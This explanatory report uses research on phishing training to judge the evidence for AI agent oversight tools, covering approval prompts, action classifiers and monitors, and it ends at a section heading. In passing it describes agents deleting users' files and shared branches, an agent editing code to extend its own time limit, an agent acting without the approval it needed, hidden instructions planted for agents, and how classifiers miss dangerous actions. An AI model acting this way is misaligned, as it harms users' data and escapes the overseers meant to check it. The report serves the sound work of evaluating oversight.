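# Judging whether AI oversight tools work: lessons from research on phishing training

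## What phishing training and AI oversight tools claim to do

Phishing is email fraud in which an attacker poses as an employer, a bank or a software company to try to get the recipient to click a link, type in a password or download malicious software. Organisations have spent about two decades training their staff to recognise these messages, and a large industry sells them the training. The companies that build AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by running commands, editing files or using other software) now offer oversight tools with a similar purpose, which is to help detect and stop an agent's harmful actions.

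Phishing training and AI oversight tools are both meant to prevent harm, which makes it hard to tell whether they work. If a hospital trains its nurses and then has a year with few incidents, the reason may be the training or just chance. Researchers have already faced this problem with phishing training. Early laboratory studies showed clear benefits, but large trials later found much smaller ones. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues report that trained staff at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation, clicked on test emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained staff.

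### Training people to spot phishing

In simulated phishing, an organisation tests its own staff by sending them harmless imitations of fraudulent emails. The story in the email is the lure, and the share of recipients who click the link is the click rate. UC San Diego Health sent its employees one such email about once a month in 2023. The lures included a change to the vacation policy and a parking violation.

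An employee who clicks on a simulated phishing email usually gets embedded training, a web page that opens immediately, explains that the email was a test and teaches the reader how to spot the next one. According to Ho and colleagues, Kumaraguru and colleagues proposed the method, arguing from learning science that people learn by doing and from immediate feedback. The page can be a fixed list of tips or a question-and-answer exercise. Some of the San Diego staff were shown the email they had just clicked on, with the warning signs marked in red.

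Annual awareness training is probably the more familiar kind. Every employee works through security videos and quizzes once a year, whether or not they have ever clicked on a phishing link. San Diego's training came from KnowBe4, a security training company, and the personnel system reassigned it 365 days after an employee last finished it. Organisations have reasons to run these programmes besides a belief that they work. The US Department of Health and Human Services recommends both annual training and monthly simulations to medium and large healthcare organisations, and some employers train their staff to satisfy regulations or insurance guidelines.

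### AI agents and the tools that oversee them

Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe an agent as a language model joined to an "action layer". The user states a goal, the model turns it into steps, and the action layer carries them out using files, websites and other software. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in their survey of 30 agent products, *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, point out that an agent can do damage directly, whereas a chatbot's bad advice usually does damage only when somebody follows it.

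The simplest oversight tool is the approval prompt, a request for a person to allow or refuse the agent's next action. In the typical case, described by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, the agent stops midway through a programming task and asks the developer for permission to run a command or change the code. Some agents that operate a web browser ask only before risky steps such as a login or a payment. Michael and Roesner (2026) compared five commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission* and found that four relied on approval prompts at least some of the time.

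An action classifier is a model that takes the approver's place, allowing or blocking each action before it runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and gives an example from an internal log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning disused parallel versions of a project's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them. The classifier is meant to block this command because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine, and nobody could have undone the deletion.

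Routine actions such as reading a file skip the classifier. For other actions, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because these might sway it towards a bad decision. A quick first pass gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. Any action it flags goes to a slower second pass that reasons about the case. If the second pass also blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to a person.

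A classifier's miss rate (or false-negative rate) is the share of dangerous actions it lets through. Its false-alarm rate (or false-positive rate) is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Lowering one tends to raise the other. With the quick pass alone, Anthropic measured a false-alarm rate of 8.5% on ordinary work and a miss rate of 6.6% on a set of real dangerous actions. The slower pass cut the false-alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%.

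A monitor is a model that reads records of what an agent did and flags suspicious ones for people to review. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that AI companies use monitors on the agents they run internally, partly because they are concerned that a model with goals of its own might sabotage research into its risks. Passi and Singh describe a milder case, in which the software company Sakana AI was testing an agent that ran scientific experiments. When some experiments exceeded their time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit. A monitor reading the record of that session could flag the edit, and an engineer would then decide what to do about it. Because the monitor reads the record after the agent has acted, it can help people contain the damage or prevent a repeat, but it cannot stop the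 action it flags.

### From delivery to losses

For any of these interventions to save somebody data or money, it has to reach the person or system it is meant for, and someone or something has to attend to it. Harmful actions then have to become less frequent, and losses have to fall as a result.

Training lessons and approval prompts often fail to reach users. Embedded training reaches only the people who click, and in the median San Diego simulation that was 10% of recipients, so most got no lesson that month. Approval prompts arrive so often that people turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, when the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. Sometimes a prompt is missing without the user knowing. Michael and Roesner set Anthropic's Claude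 chatbot to "Needs approval" and watched it create an email draft without asking, apparently because a model had approved the action in the user's place.

People may pay little attention to an intervention even when it reaches them. More than half of the embedded training sessions at San Diego ended within ten seconds, and fewer than 24% of users formally completed the material. Attention to approval prompts is harder to measure. Anthropic found that Claude Code users accept 93% of them, but most prompts concern harmless commands, so a careful reviewer would also accept nearly all of them. The survey by Wu and colleagues is better evidence. It found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote still often approved at least one type of action without close review.

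Looking closely is not always enough either. A request to run "python3 setup.py" seems routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Of the 290 file-damage reports, 31 involved prompts that told the user too little. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that how closely people scrutinise an agent depends on trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action. With monitors, a flagged record has to pass through several stages before a person sees it. GovAI observes that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag staged attacks, but not how many of the flagged records get past later filters and reach a human reviewer.

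Attention must then change what happens. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring and intervening as separate activities, and an overseer must be able to both understand that something is wrong and stop it. An employee can read a training page to the end and still click on next month's phishing email, and a user in a hurry can see a classifier block a command and then run it by hand.

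The effect on losses is even less direct, although Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight as oversight that makes harms less likely and less severe. Some harmful actions do far more damage than others. A tool that prevents ten overwritten scratch files but misses one deleted customer database has reduced harmful actions but barely changed the losses. Similarly, reducing the number of employees who would give away a password from forty to thirty does little to stop a phishing attacker who needs only one.

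### Four claims that sound alike

"It works" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the next.

| Claim | Phishing training | Oversight tool |
|---|---|---|
| It catches staged cases in a test | Staff pick out the fakes in a line-up of emails | A classifier blocks dangerous commands that researchers wrote |
| It catches real cases in use | Staff recognise emails from actual attackers | A monitor flags a harmful session that nobody staged |
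| It reduces harmful actions | Staff give away fewer passwords than they would have without the training | Agents delete or leak less than they would have without the tool |
| It reduces losses | Breaches become rarer or cheaper | Organisations lose less data, money and working time |

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) concludes that the company's classifier matched or outperformed manual review on every measure, and it supports this with several kinds of evidence. In one study, 1,053 paid testers each saw a single staged approval prompt that showed a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. The company also describes three real harmful actions that the classifier stopped in its own offices, but a miss rate can't be calculated from these without a count of the harmful actions it missed.

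To measure harmful actions, Anthropic compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those under the classifier. This comparison is closer to what a buyer wants to know, but people could choose their own mode, so the two groups of sessions may have differed in other ways. The closest measure of losses is a severity score from 0 to 10, which a model assigned.

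The same tool can also perform differently on staged and real cases. The classifier that missed 17% of real dangerous actions missed only 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company. Staging may not explain the whole gap, because the two sets contain different kinds of danger. The real set also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, since its 52 actions came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later.

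The realism of phishing simulations is harder to judge. The San Diego emails went to real employees on ordinary working days, which is much more realistic than a laboratory line-up, but the organisation wrote the lures and no criminal was involved.

### Fewer than what?

An intervention reduces harmful actions if fewer occur than would have occurred without it. The usual way to estimate how many would have occurred is to use a control group of people, teams or sessions that do not get the intervention. With random assignment, the groups differ only by chance at the start. At San Diego, control group members who clicked on a test email saw an ordinary "404 error" page that did not mention phishing.

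Without a control group, an organisation can easily mistake a difference between lures for an effect of training. Click rates for the ten San Diego lures ranged from 1.8%, for a message about an Outlook password, to 30.8%, for one about the vacation policy. An organisation that sent the vacation email in January and the password email in June would see its click rate fall sharply, and might well credit the training in between, even if nobody had learned anything. Ho and colleagues could separate the effect of training from that of the lure because each lure went to some people in every group.

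In a hypothetical example, a company runs 2,000 agent sessions in a month and randomly assigns 1,000 of them to have an action classifier, leaving the other 1,000 as a control group. In the control group, 20 sessions end in a harmful action. In the classifier group, agents attempt one dangerous action in each of 20 sessions. The classifier blocks 12 of these actions and misses 8, a miss rate of 40%. In 2 of the 12 blocked cases, the user then runs the command by hand. Harm therefore occurs in 10 sessions with the classifier, compared with 20 without it.

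The absolute reduction is the difference between the two rates, 2% minus 1%, or one percentage point. The relative reduction is that difference as a share of the control group's rate, here 50%. Both figures are correct, but an advertisement will tend to use the relative one. An absolute reduction of one percentage point means that the company must cover about 100 sessions to prevent one harmful one. Neither figure can be calculated from the miss rate alone, because the miss rate doesn't account for what users do after a block. Using only the miss rate would have suggested a 60% reduction. With counts this small, chance would produce a gap of ten or more sessions about one time in twelve even if the classifier did nothing.

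Suppose the agents with the classifier also took 50,000 harmless actions, and the classifier blocked 500 of them, a false-alarm rate of 1%. Even at this low rate, only 12 of the 512 actions it blocked were dangerous, or about one in 43. Users could reasonably come to see blocks as a nuisance.

### Why phishing training is a useful guide

That arithmetic comes from how rare harm is in both fields. Anthropic tested its classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions but had only 52 real dangerous ones, since each required an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody to record it. Both fields also face opponents who respond to defences. Phishers change their lures, and people who attack agents hide instructions in web pages or files for the agent to read. Michael and Roesner note that models used as guards are vulnerable to attacks that adapt to them.

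Hospital staff get phishing emails in the middle of a shift, and developers get approval prompts in the middle of a project, dozens or hundreds of times a day according to Anthropic. Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one because people grow complacent. The comparison with phishing training has limits, since a classifier does not get tired or forget its training as staff do, but much AI oversight still depends on a busy person to approve or reject an action.

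In both markets, the seller often supplies the measure of success. The security company Proofpoint provided San Diego's simulation platform, which also recorded clicks and the time staff spent on the training page. Developers of AI agents often publish no measure. Staufer and colleagues found that the developers of 25 of the 30 products disclosed no internal safety results, and they found no information about third-party testing for 23 of the products.

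## Randomised trials of phishing training at work

Researchers have run at least five randomised trials of phishing training on employees doing their ordinary jobs, covering about 53,000 people in total. The results range from a slight harm to a moderate benefit, and differences in what the control groups saw explain some of the disagreement.

### The UC San Diego Health trial

The largest of the five is the trial by Ho and colleagues at UC San Diego Health. After removing temporary workers, shared mailboxes and people who never logged in, they had 19,789 full-time employees in five randomly assigned groups of about 3,950. Four groups got training whenever they clicked on a test email. The training was either a fixed page of tips or a question-and-answer exercise, and each came in a generic version and a version about the email they had just clicked on. The control group saw an error page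 when they clicked. All five groups still had to take the annual security course.

Each employee received eight test emails between January and October 2023, at most one a month. The researchers also randomly split every group into four tracks, which received the emails in different orders.

The average click rate across the ten lures was 13.8% in the control group and 12.0% in the four training groups, a difference of 1.7 percentage points before rounding. The groups were large enough to detect a difference of five points, which is about what a buyer might hope for, but the observed difference was about a third of that.

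The gap between trained staff and the control group also varied by lure. A message about a problem with a login account fooled 3.4% of the control group and about 1.1% of trained staff. The vacation-policy email produced hardly any difference, with 31.0% of the control group clicking and between 29.9% and 32.0% of each training group. For the Outlook password email, the control group did better than three of the four training groups.

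A gap of 1.7 percentage points means about one fewer click for every 59 emails sent. A hospital that sent one test email a month to each of its 1,000 staff would have about 17 fewer clicks each month, but still about 120.

These averages include everyone in the training groups, even people who had not yet clicked and so had never seen a training page. If the pages produced the whole benefit, the effect on those who saw one must have been larger than 1.7 points. But an organisation can't choose to send the pages only to people who will benefit, so the average over all staff is the figure that matters to a buyer. Avoiding one phishing email was also a poor predictor of avoiding the next. By the eighth month 56% of employees had clicked at least once, and hundreds of them had not clicked in any of the seven earlier tests.

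### How 9.5% and 1.7 points describe the same result

Ho and colleagues also report that a trained user was "9.5% less likely" to click. This figure comes from a statistical model's estimated odds ratio of 0.905 (95% confidence interval 0.863 to 0.950). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. At a click rate of 13.8%, the odds of a click are 0.138 divided by 0.862, or 0.160. Multiplying by 0.905 gives 0.145, which corresponds to a click rate of 12.7%. Odds 9.5% lower therefore mean about 1.1 fewer clicks per 100 emails (95% confidence interval about 0.6 to 1.7).

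The model's estimate is close to the raw gap of 1.7 points. It differs because the model leaves out the first month, when nobody had yet seen a training page, and adjusts for the lure, the month, the order of the emails and the number of times each person had already clicked. The last adjustment is debatable because training can reduce the number of earlier clicks, so adjusting for it may hide a little of the benefit. The raw averages are also flawed because a filter wrongly quarantined the test emails for part of the control group in two of the months, and the researchers had to drop those data. Both estimates of the benefit are between one and two points.

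The raw gap of 1.7 percentage points is a relative reduction of about 12%. According to UC San Diego's press release, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, embedded training reduced the likelihood of clicking "by 2%". That figure is the 1.7 points rounded up, but most readers would take it as a relative reduction, from 13.8% to about 13.5%.

### Annual training

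The same trial provides weaker evidence on annual training, because every employee had to take the course, leaving no untrained group for comparison. The course was an online module of 35 to 40 minutes, according to *Phishing Training Falls Short*, by the trade site Expert Insights. Staff were due to take it at different times of the year, so on the day of any test email some had finished it the week before and others eleven months earlier.

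Ho and colleagues reasoned that if the course taught people to spot phishing, those who had taken it recently should click less. Earlier research had found that people's scores on security quizzes return to their starting level within about five months. In San Diego, the time since the course made no significant difference to how often people clicked. Each additional 30 days multiplied the odds of clicking by 0.998 (confidence interval 0.996 to 1.000), so people who had trained longer ago clicked, if anything, very slightly less.

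This almost rules out a benefit that wears off gradually over the year, but not one that lasts for years or disappears within days. The timing of the course also wasn't random. On average, about 16% of staff were overdue, and people who put off a compulsory course may also handle email differently.

### What staff did with the training pages

Few employees spent long on any of the four training pages. A session counted as completed if the user pressed a button at the end.

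| Training page | Closed at once | Median time | Completed | Average click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, static | 39.7% | 7 seconds | 32.6% | 12.2% |
| Generic, interactive | 51.3% | 0 seconds | 15.6% | 11.9% |
| Specific to the email, static | 37.3% | 10 seconds | 24.2% | 12.0% |
| Specific to the email, interactive | 44.3% | 6 seconds | 23.5% | 12.1% |

Some of the times recorded as zero may come from browsers that block the timing script, but it is fairly clear that most sessions were short. The page was open for less than a minute in more than three quarters of sessions and for more than 90 seconds in only 5.5%. By comparison, participants in one laboratory study spent 15 minutes on their training.

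Staff completed 23% of the 9,049 training sessions that were their first and 24% of the 6,283 that were repeats, so boredom with repeated training does not seem to explain the low completion rate. Ho and colleagues think it more likely that employees regard security as secondary to whatever they were doing when the email arrived.

### Four other trials

Caputo, Pfleeger and colleagues (2014), in *Going Spear Phishing*, ran the earliest of the five trials, with 1,359 staff of an organisation based in Washington, DC. They sent three emails, in February, May and September 2011. Staff in the training groups who clicked saw a page that marked the warning signs in colour. The page had four versions, each stressing either the harm avoided or the harm risked, to either the reader or colleagues. Staff in the control group who clicked saw a short notice that they had fallen for a phishing email, with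 no advice on spotting the next one.

In the first round, 60% of all staff clicked. Among those who clicked, 34% of the trained staff clicked again in the second round, compared with 36% of the control group. The four versions did not differ significantly either. But only 173 people in the control group had clicked in the first round, so the true effect could be anything from about 6 points more clicking to about 11 points less. A benefit of the size found in San Diego is well within that range.

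*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a trial at a large company in logistics, finance, transport and IT services. The company sent eight test emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. Half of the employees saw a training page if they did something dangerous after opening an email, such as typing a password into the fake website. The other half never learned that the email was a test.

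Each half received about 59,000 emails. The trained half clicked 3,593 times (about 6.1% of emails) and the untrained half 3,087 times (about 5.2%). The trained half took 2,730 dangerous actions (about 4.6%) and the untrained half 2,155 (about 3.7%). The trained half did much worse in relative terms, with 16% more clicks and 27% more dangerous actions, but the absolute differences were small. The gap was clearest among people who clicked on two or more emails. There were 801 of them in the trained half and 647 in the untrained half, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

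The same trial also tested warning banners, which greatly reduced clicks. A random third of staff saw a short banner on their test emails saying the message looked suspicious, a third saw a longer banner listing the reasons, and a third saw no banner. The group without banners clicked 3,964 times, the group with short banners 1,427 times (64% fewer), and the group with long banners 1,289 times. So the trial could detect a real improvement in how staff handled these emails, and the training did not produce one. However, the banners may have worked better in the trial than they would in normal use. The company put them only on its test emails, not on genuine messages that its filter flagged as doubtful, so some employees may have learned that a banner meant a test.

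In a second trial in Switzerland, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain, Jost and colleagues tried to find out which part of embedded training produces its effect. Employees who fail a test receive some teaching, but they are also reminded that phishing exists and may worry about what their employer will think. The researchers sent three emails to 4,554 employees between August and October 2021 and counted a test as failed when an employee submitted login details.

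Some of those who failed a test saw the usual training page. Others instead got an email the next morning warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training, with their manager copied in. A third group got both, and a control group got neither. The table shows how many of those who failed at least one test went on to fail two or all three.

| What people got after failing | People who failed at least once | Failed two tests | Failed all three |
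|---|---|---|---|
| Training page | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning email | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Both | 143 | 13.3% | 0.7% |
| Nothing | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |

The training page reduced repeat failures, but the warning email, which taught nothing, did at least as well, and adding the page to the email brought no significant further reduction. When only clicks were counted, the training page did no better than no intervention, and the warning email did better than both. Lain and colleagues conclude that embedded training works as a reminder and that its content adds little.

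This reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is thinner than the percentages make it look. In the "failed all three" column, 7.9% of the control group is 10 people and 0.7% of the training group is one person, and most of the measured benefit of training comes from that difference. The emails also did more than remind people, because they carried a threat and went to the person's manager. No group received a reminder without a threat or a lesson.

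The fifth trial, reported in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), tested a different kind of training on 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company. About 6,000 watched video lectures and took a quiz. Another 6,000 did the same and then practised on a series of sample emails. Both groups had to finish their training before the test, a single email that arrived within the next three months. The control group took the training only after the study.

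Of the trained staff, 10.5% clicked, compared with 9.8% of the control group (p = 0.450). Trained staff also reported the email to the security team slightly more often, at 9.7% compared with 8.9%. Chance could easily explain both differences.

The title overstates what the data show. Because the company needed most of its employees to complete the training for regulatory reasons, the control group had only 462 people. A rough calculation puts the true effect anywhere between a 2.1-point decrease and a 3.5-point increase in the click rate, so the trial can't exclude a benefit like the one in San Diego, though it makes a large benefit unlikely. Training may have helped with the most convincing emails. It seemed to increase clicking on easy lures, and its effect on hard lures was better by more than nine points. But the small control group was divided among three levels of difficulty, so this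 result is a reason to run another trial but is not yet reliable.

### Where the trials disagree

| Trial | Staff | Test emails per person | Control group after a click | Trained and control groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caputo and colleagues | 1,359 | 3 in seven months | Notice that they had been phished | 34% and 36% of first-round clickers clicked again |
| *Phishing in Organizations* | 14,733 | 8 in 15 months | No explanation | 6.1% and 5.2% of emails clicked |
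| Lain and colleagues | 4,554 | 3 in about six weeks | No explanation | 0.7% and 7.9% of those who failed once failed all three |
| Ho and colleagues | 19,789 | 8 in ten months | Error page | 12.0% and 13.8% of emails clicked |
| Rozema and Davis | 12,511 | 1 | No training beforehand | 10.5% and 9.8% of emails clicked |

Three of the trials are easy to reconcile. The San Diego estimate is the most precise, and the results of Caputo and colleagues and of Rozema and Davis are too uncertain to contradict it.

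The control groups may also account for part of the pattern. If most of the benefit comes from the shock of being caught, the trial by Caputo and colleagues would have missed it, because both groups got that shock and the trial measured only what the teaching added. The San Diego trial measured the teaching and the shock together, because its control group saw an error page, which might have made a few people suspicious but gave them no information. Somebody testing approval prompts for AI agents would have to make a similar choice. Comparing a prompt with no prompt measures the combined effect of the pause and the information in the prompt. To measure the effect of the information alone, they would need to compare the prompt with a bare "Continue?" button.

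Timing may also explain why the results differ. Lain and colleagues point out that the trials that found no improvement left longer gaps between emails than their own did. In their trial, emails arrived at least two weeks apart, and repeat failures fell. San Diego's emails came about monthly, and clicks fell a little. The average gap was nearly two months in *Phishing in Organizations* and more than three in the trial by Caputo and colleagues, and neither found a benefit. This pattern would fit a reminder that wears off within weeks, but the four trials also used different lures and defined failure differently. Both Swiss trials sent emails at random intervals, but neither reports whether people did better after short gaps than after long ones.

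Fading can't explain why the trained staff in *Phishing in Organizations* did worse, since a reminder that has worn off should leave people where they started. The paper suggests that the training gave them a false sense of security. In a survey after the trial, 43% of respondents who remembered the training page agreed that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% that the company was protecting them from bad emails. But only 151 of the 1,000 employees invited completed the survey, and it could not show that those who felt safe clicked more. Some of the 25 people Lain and colleagues later interviewed had the same misunderstanding, and one had thought the training page was a feature IT had built to protect staff. Still, the San Diego study used similar pages on more people and found a small benefit, so an organisation should probably not expect harm.

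### The case for training

Caputo and colleagues offered four possible explanations for their result: embedded training might not work, people might need more repetition, the training page might have been poor, or people might not have read it. The last three are still the main arguments for training, and the later trials provide some evidence on each.

**Poor content.** The trials used pages from several suppliers, and researchers who compared versions directly found little difference in results. The averages for San Diego's four pages are within 0.3 points of each other. Neither the framing that Caputo and colleagues tested nor the practice exercises that Rozema and Davis tested significantly affected clicks.

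The best evidence that content matters comes from a study without random assignment. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 phishing campaigns among 19,341 university staff. People who clicked on one test were more likely to click on the next, even after the study adjusted for lasting differences between employees. The increase was 6.2 points with a plain training page, but only 0.1 points with a page that addressed the emotions or mental shortcuts behind the click and also urged people to report suspicious emails. However, each campaign had its own email as well as its own page, and with only 17 campaigns it is hard to tell whether the page or something else about the campaign made the difference. A university could settle the question cheaply by assigning the two kinds of page at random.

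Ho and colleagues accept that a very different method, such as live lessons in which an instructor discusses each person's mistakes, might do much better. No trial can rule out every untried method, but the possibility of a better one is little help to an organisation about to buy an existing product.

Most people skip the training, and Ho and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the small effect they found. If staff close the page within seconds, the right estimate of the training's effect at work includes those staff. An approval prompt that protects people only when they read it has the same weakness.

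Training might still work well for people who pay attention, and one result from San Diego seems to support this. Among staff shown the interactive pages, those who completed at least one session had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who saw the training without completing it (odds ratio 0.809, confidence interval 0.730 to 0.896).

Comparing employees who finished the training with those who didn't can mislead, because employees chose whether to finish. Suppose a fifth of staff are conscientious people who both complete training and check their emails carefully. They would click on fewer phishing links than their colleagues even if the training page had taught them nothing, so the page would appear to work. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because it determined who was offered the interactive page, not who finished it.

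Ho and colleagues reply that if carefulness were the explanation, people who completed the static pages should also have been less likely to click, and they were not. Those who had completed at least one static session had slightly higher odds of clicking (odds ratio 1.059), a difference that could be due to chance. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the same sort of person completes both kinds of page. Users had to answer every question to finish an interactive session, but only had to reach a button at the bottom to finish a static page. The generic interactive page had half the completion rate of the generic static one, so those who finished it may well have been more diligent, a possibility the researchers leave open.

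Hydari and colleagues found the reverse among university staff. Compared with people who had not clicked, clickers who spent at least 20 seconds on the training page were 8.0 points more likely to click on the next test, and those who left within ten seconds or let the page time out were 6.9 points more likely. They suggest that a friendly page with no penalty may teach people that clicking is safe. Self-selection could also contribute here, in the other direction. Because comparisons between readers and non-readers can favour either side, it is unwise to rely on just one.

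A better test is to make people take the training and compare them with a control group. Rozema and Davis did this and found no benefit, although with the wide margin of error already described. Lain and colleagues made training compulsory for people who had failed twice and found no significant improvement over similar people in the control group. Only about 20 people in the group they analysed had failed that often, so the trial could have missed even a substantial benefit. Their interviews suggest why compulsory training might not help. The few interviewees who had read the training page said they already knew its advice. They said they had clicked because they were rushing through a full inbox, and teaching people to recognise phishing does little if they aren't checking for it.

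A few seconds of training a month is very little, and a 40-minute course once a year is not much more. In the San Diego data, people who completed more sessions did not do better. Each additional static session was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking later, and interactive sessions had no clear relationship with later clicking. But people could complete several sessions only if they kept clicking on test emails, so the most susceptible staff got the most training. These figures therefore do not show whether static training does harm or whether more training would help.

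Ho and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Gordon and colleagues, in which hospital employees who had failed at least five phishing tests in two years had to take an intensive course. Afterwards, they still failed tests more often than other staff. The course may still have helped, because the other staff had never been as susceptible. The right comparison would have been with equally susceptible employees who did not take the course.

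A better defence of the training is that, in at least four of the five trials, the control group already had some exposure to anti-phishing efforts. The control groups in San Diego and Washington took the annual course, and both Swiss trials took place in companies that already ran phishing tests and training. The trials therefore estimate what another round of training adds for such staff. They don't show what training would do for a workforce that had never heard of phishing, where the first lesson might help much more than the tenth. But many organisations already train their staff every year and are deciding whether to pay for more. For them, the control groups are about the right comparison, and the most precise estimate available is one click avoided for every 59 emails.

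## Laboratory studies and benchmark tests

Before the large trials, laboratory studies gave good reason to expect phishing training to prevent more than one click for every 59 emails. These studies had reported improvements since 2007, and they take far less time and money than a trial on 20,000 employees. Developers and academics now test action classifiers in a similar way. They assemble a set of actions, decide which ones the classifier should block, and count its mistakes.

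### The early phishing studies

Kumaraguru and colleagues first tested embedded training in a laboratory (*Protecting People from Phishing*, 2007). They compared standard security notices about phishing with two training pages, one text-based and the other a comic strip, and concluded that embedded training worked better. *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* (2021), a survey of the field, lists the experiment as having 30 participants and credits the improvement to the comic strip alone.

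Caputo and colleagues pointed out that the participants were students playing a role. Instead of reading their own email, they had to imagine how they would respond to a message in their inbox. In his doctoral thesis, *PhishGuru*, Kumaraguru (2009) reports a follow-up experiment in which participants played a character called Bobby Smith.

In other studies, people took a quiz or picked out the fakes from a set of emails, before and after a lesson. According to Ho and colleagues, most of these studies used university students, and scores generally rose. In one study from CyLab, Carnegie Mellon University's security research institute, people judged some websites, read training material and then judged ten more. The trained group became significantly better at identifying fake sites, but it also rejected more real ones.

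The extra false alarms matter because someone who leaves the training suspicious of every website will catch more fakes without having learned to tell them from real sites. Training doesn't always make people more suspicious. Kumaraguru found that embedded training did not make people less willing to click on links in legitimate messages. But a study that reports only the share of fakes caught can't show whether people got better at recognizing fakes or just became more suspicious.

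Small samples probably made the early gains look larger than they were. A study that splits thirty people into three groups has about ten in each. If two groups of ten each face a single phishing email, the difference is statistically significant only if at least five more people fall for it in one group than in the other, a gap of 50 percentage points. A study of this size could not detect a benefit of 1.7 points, and any benefit it did detect would look very large. Testing each person on several emails provides more data but does not remove the problem.

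### What was different at work

Several conditions that helped people in the laboratory were missing in the workplace trials. Laboratory participants had volunteered and set aside time for training, while San Diego's staff usually closed similar training within seconds. In a quiz study, everyone in the trained group got the lesson, but embedded training at work reached only the people who clicked. The Carnegie Mellon researchers had anticipated this, writing in the CyLab slides that people could learn from web-based training materials "if only we could get them to read ..."

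Laboratory tests also came soon after the lesson, often on the same day or within two weeks. Ho and colleagues cite one study in which the improvement from a single session had disappeared after a month, roughly the gap between San Diego's test emails.

The task may be the laboratory condition that is hardest to reproduce at work. Study participants who are asked to sort emails are already checking each one for signs of fraud, while an employee with a full inbox is trying to get through it. Some of Lain and colleagues' interviewees gave this as their reason for clicking despite knowing the advice. A laboratory study can show that people recognise phishing when they look for it, but it can't show how often they look for it at work.

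Some of the early successes came from outside the laboratory. Kumaraguru also ran field studies at a Portuguese company and at Carnegie Mellon, and reported that people retained what they had learned after 28 days. *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* lists these studies with 311 and 515 participants. A benefit that lasts at least four weeks would fit the idea that training is a reminder that fades, since the workplace trials with the longest gaps between emails found no improvement. But the survey also lists a study of 892 people in which training had no effect over ten days and a positive effect over 63 days, which fading cannot explain.

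### Six miss rates for one classifier

Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to approve actions in the user's place, and researchers have tested this classifier more openly than most. Anthropic published its own figures in March 2026. An independent test, Ji, Li and colleagues' *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), followed in April. In November, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated that test on newer products. Across these studies, the classifier's miss rate ranged from 5.7% to 81%.

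| Test | What counted as dangerous | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, artificial actions | Attempts to send data outside the company | 57 of 1,000 (5.7%) |
| Anthropic, real actions | Actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later | 9 of 52 (17%) |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | Changes to anything outside a permitted set | 115 of 142 (81%) |
| Ji and colleagues, actions the classifier examined | The same | 64 of 91 (70%) |
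| Yang and colleagues, original requests | The same | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| Yang and colleagues, requests with the limits spelled out | The same | 2 of 24 (8%) |

Anthropic published percentages only, so its counts in the table are calculated from them.

### Anthropic's 52 real actions

The false-alarm rate is the most precise of Anthropic's figures. The classifier blocked about 40 of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions, or 0.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%.

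The classifier missed nine of the 52 dangerous actions, or 17%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%, so the classifier might let through as few as one dangerous action in eleven or as many as nearly one in three.

That interval accounts only for chance in which 52 actions turned up. Anthropic also used these actions to tune the classifier's quick first pass and to compare alternative designs, including one that let the classifier read the agent's explanations. A design that does best on 52 particular actions will usually do a little worse on new ones, so for this reason 17% is more likely to be too low than too high.

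The classifier missed three times as large a share of the real actions as of the artificial ones, and chance can't explain the difference. The 1,000 artificial actions give an interval of about 4.4% to 7.3%, which doesn't overlap with the interval for the real actions. The difference may instead come from the kind of judgement each set tests. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as destructive but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Few requests could be mistaken for permission to send passwords to an unknown website, so the artificial set probably tests judgements about permission much less.

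### A test built on ambiguous requests

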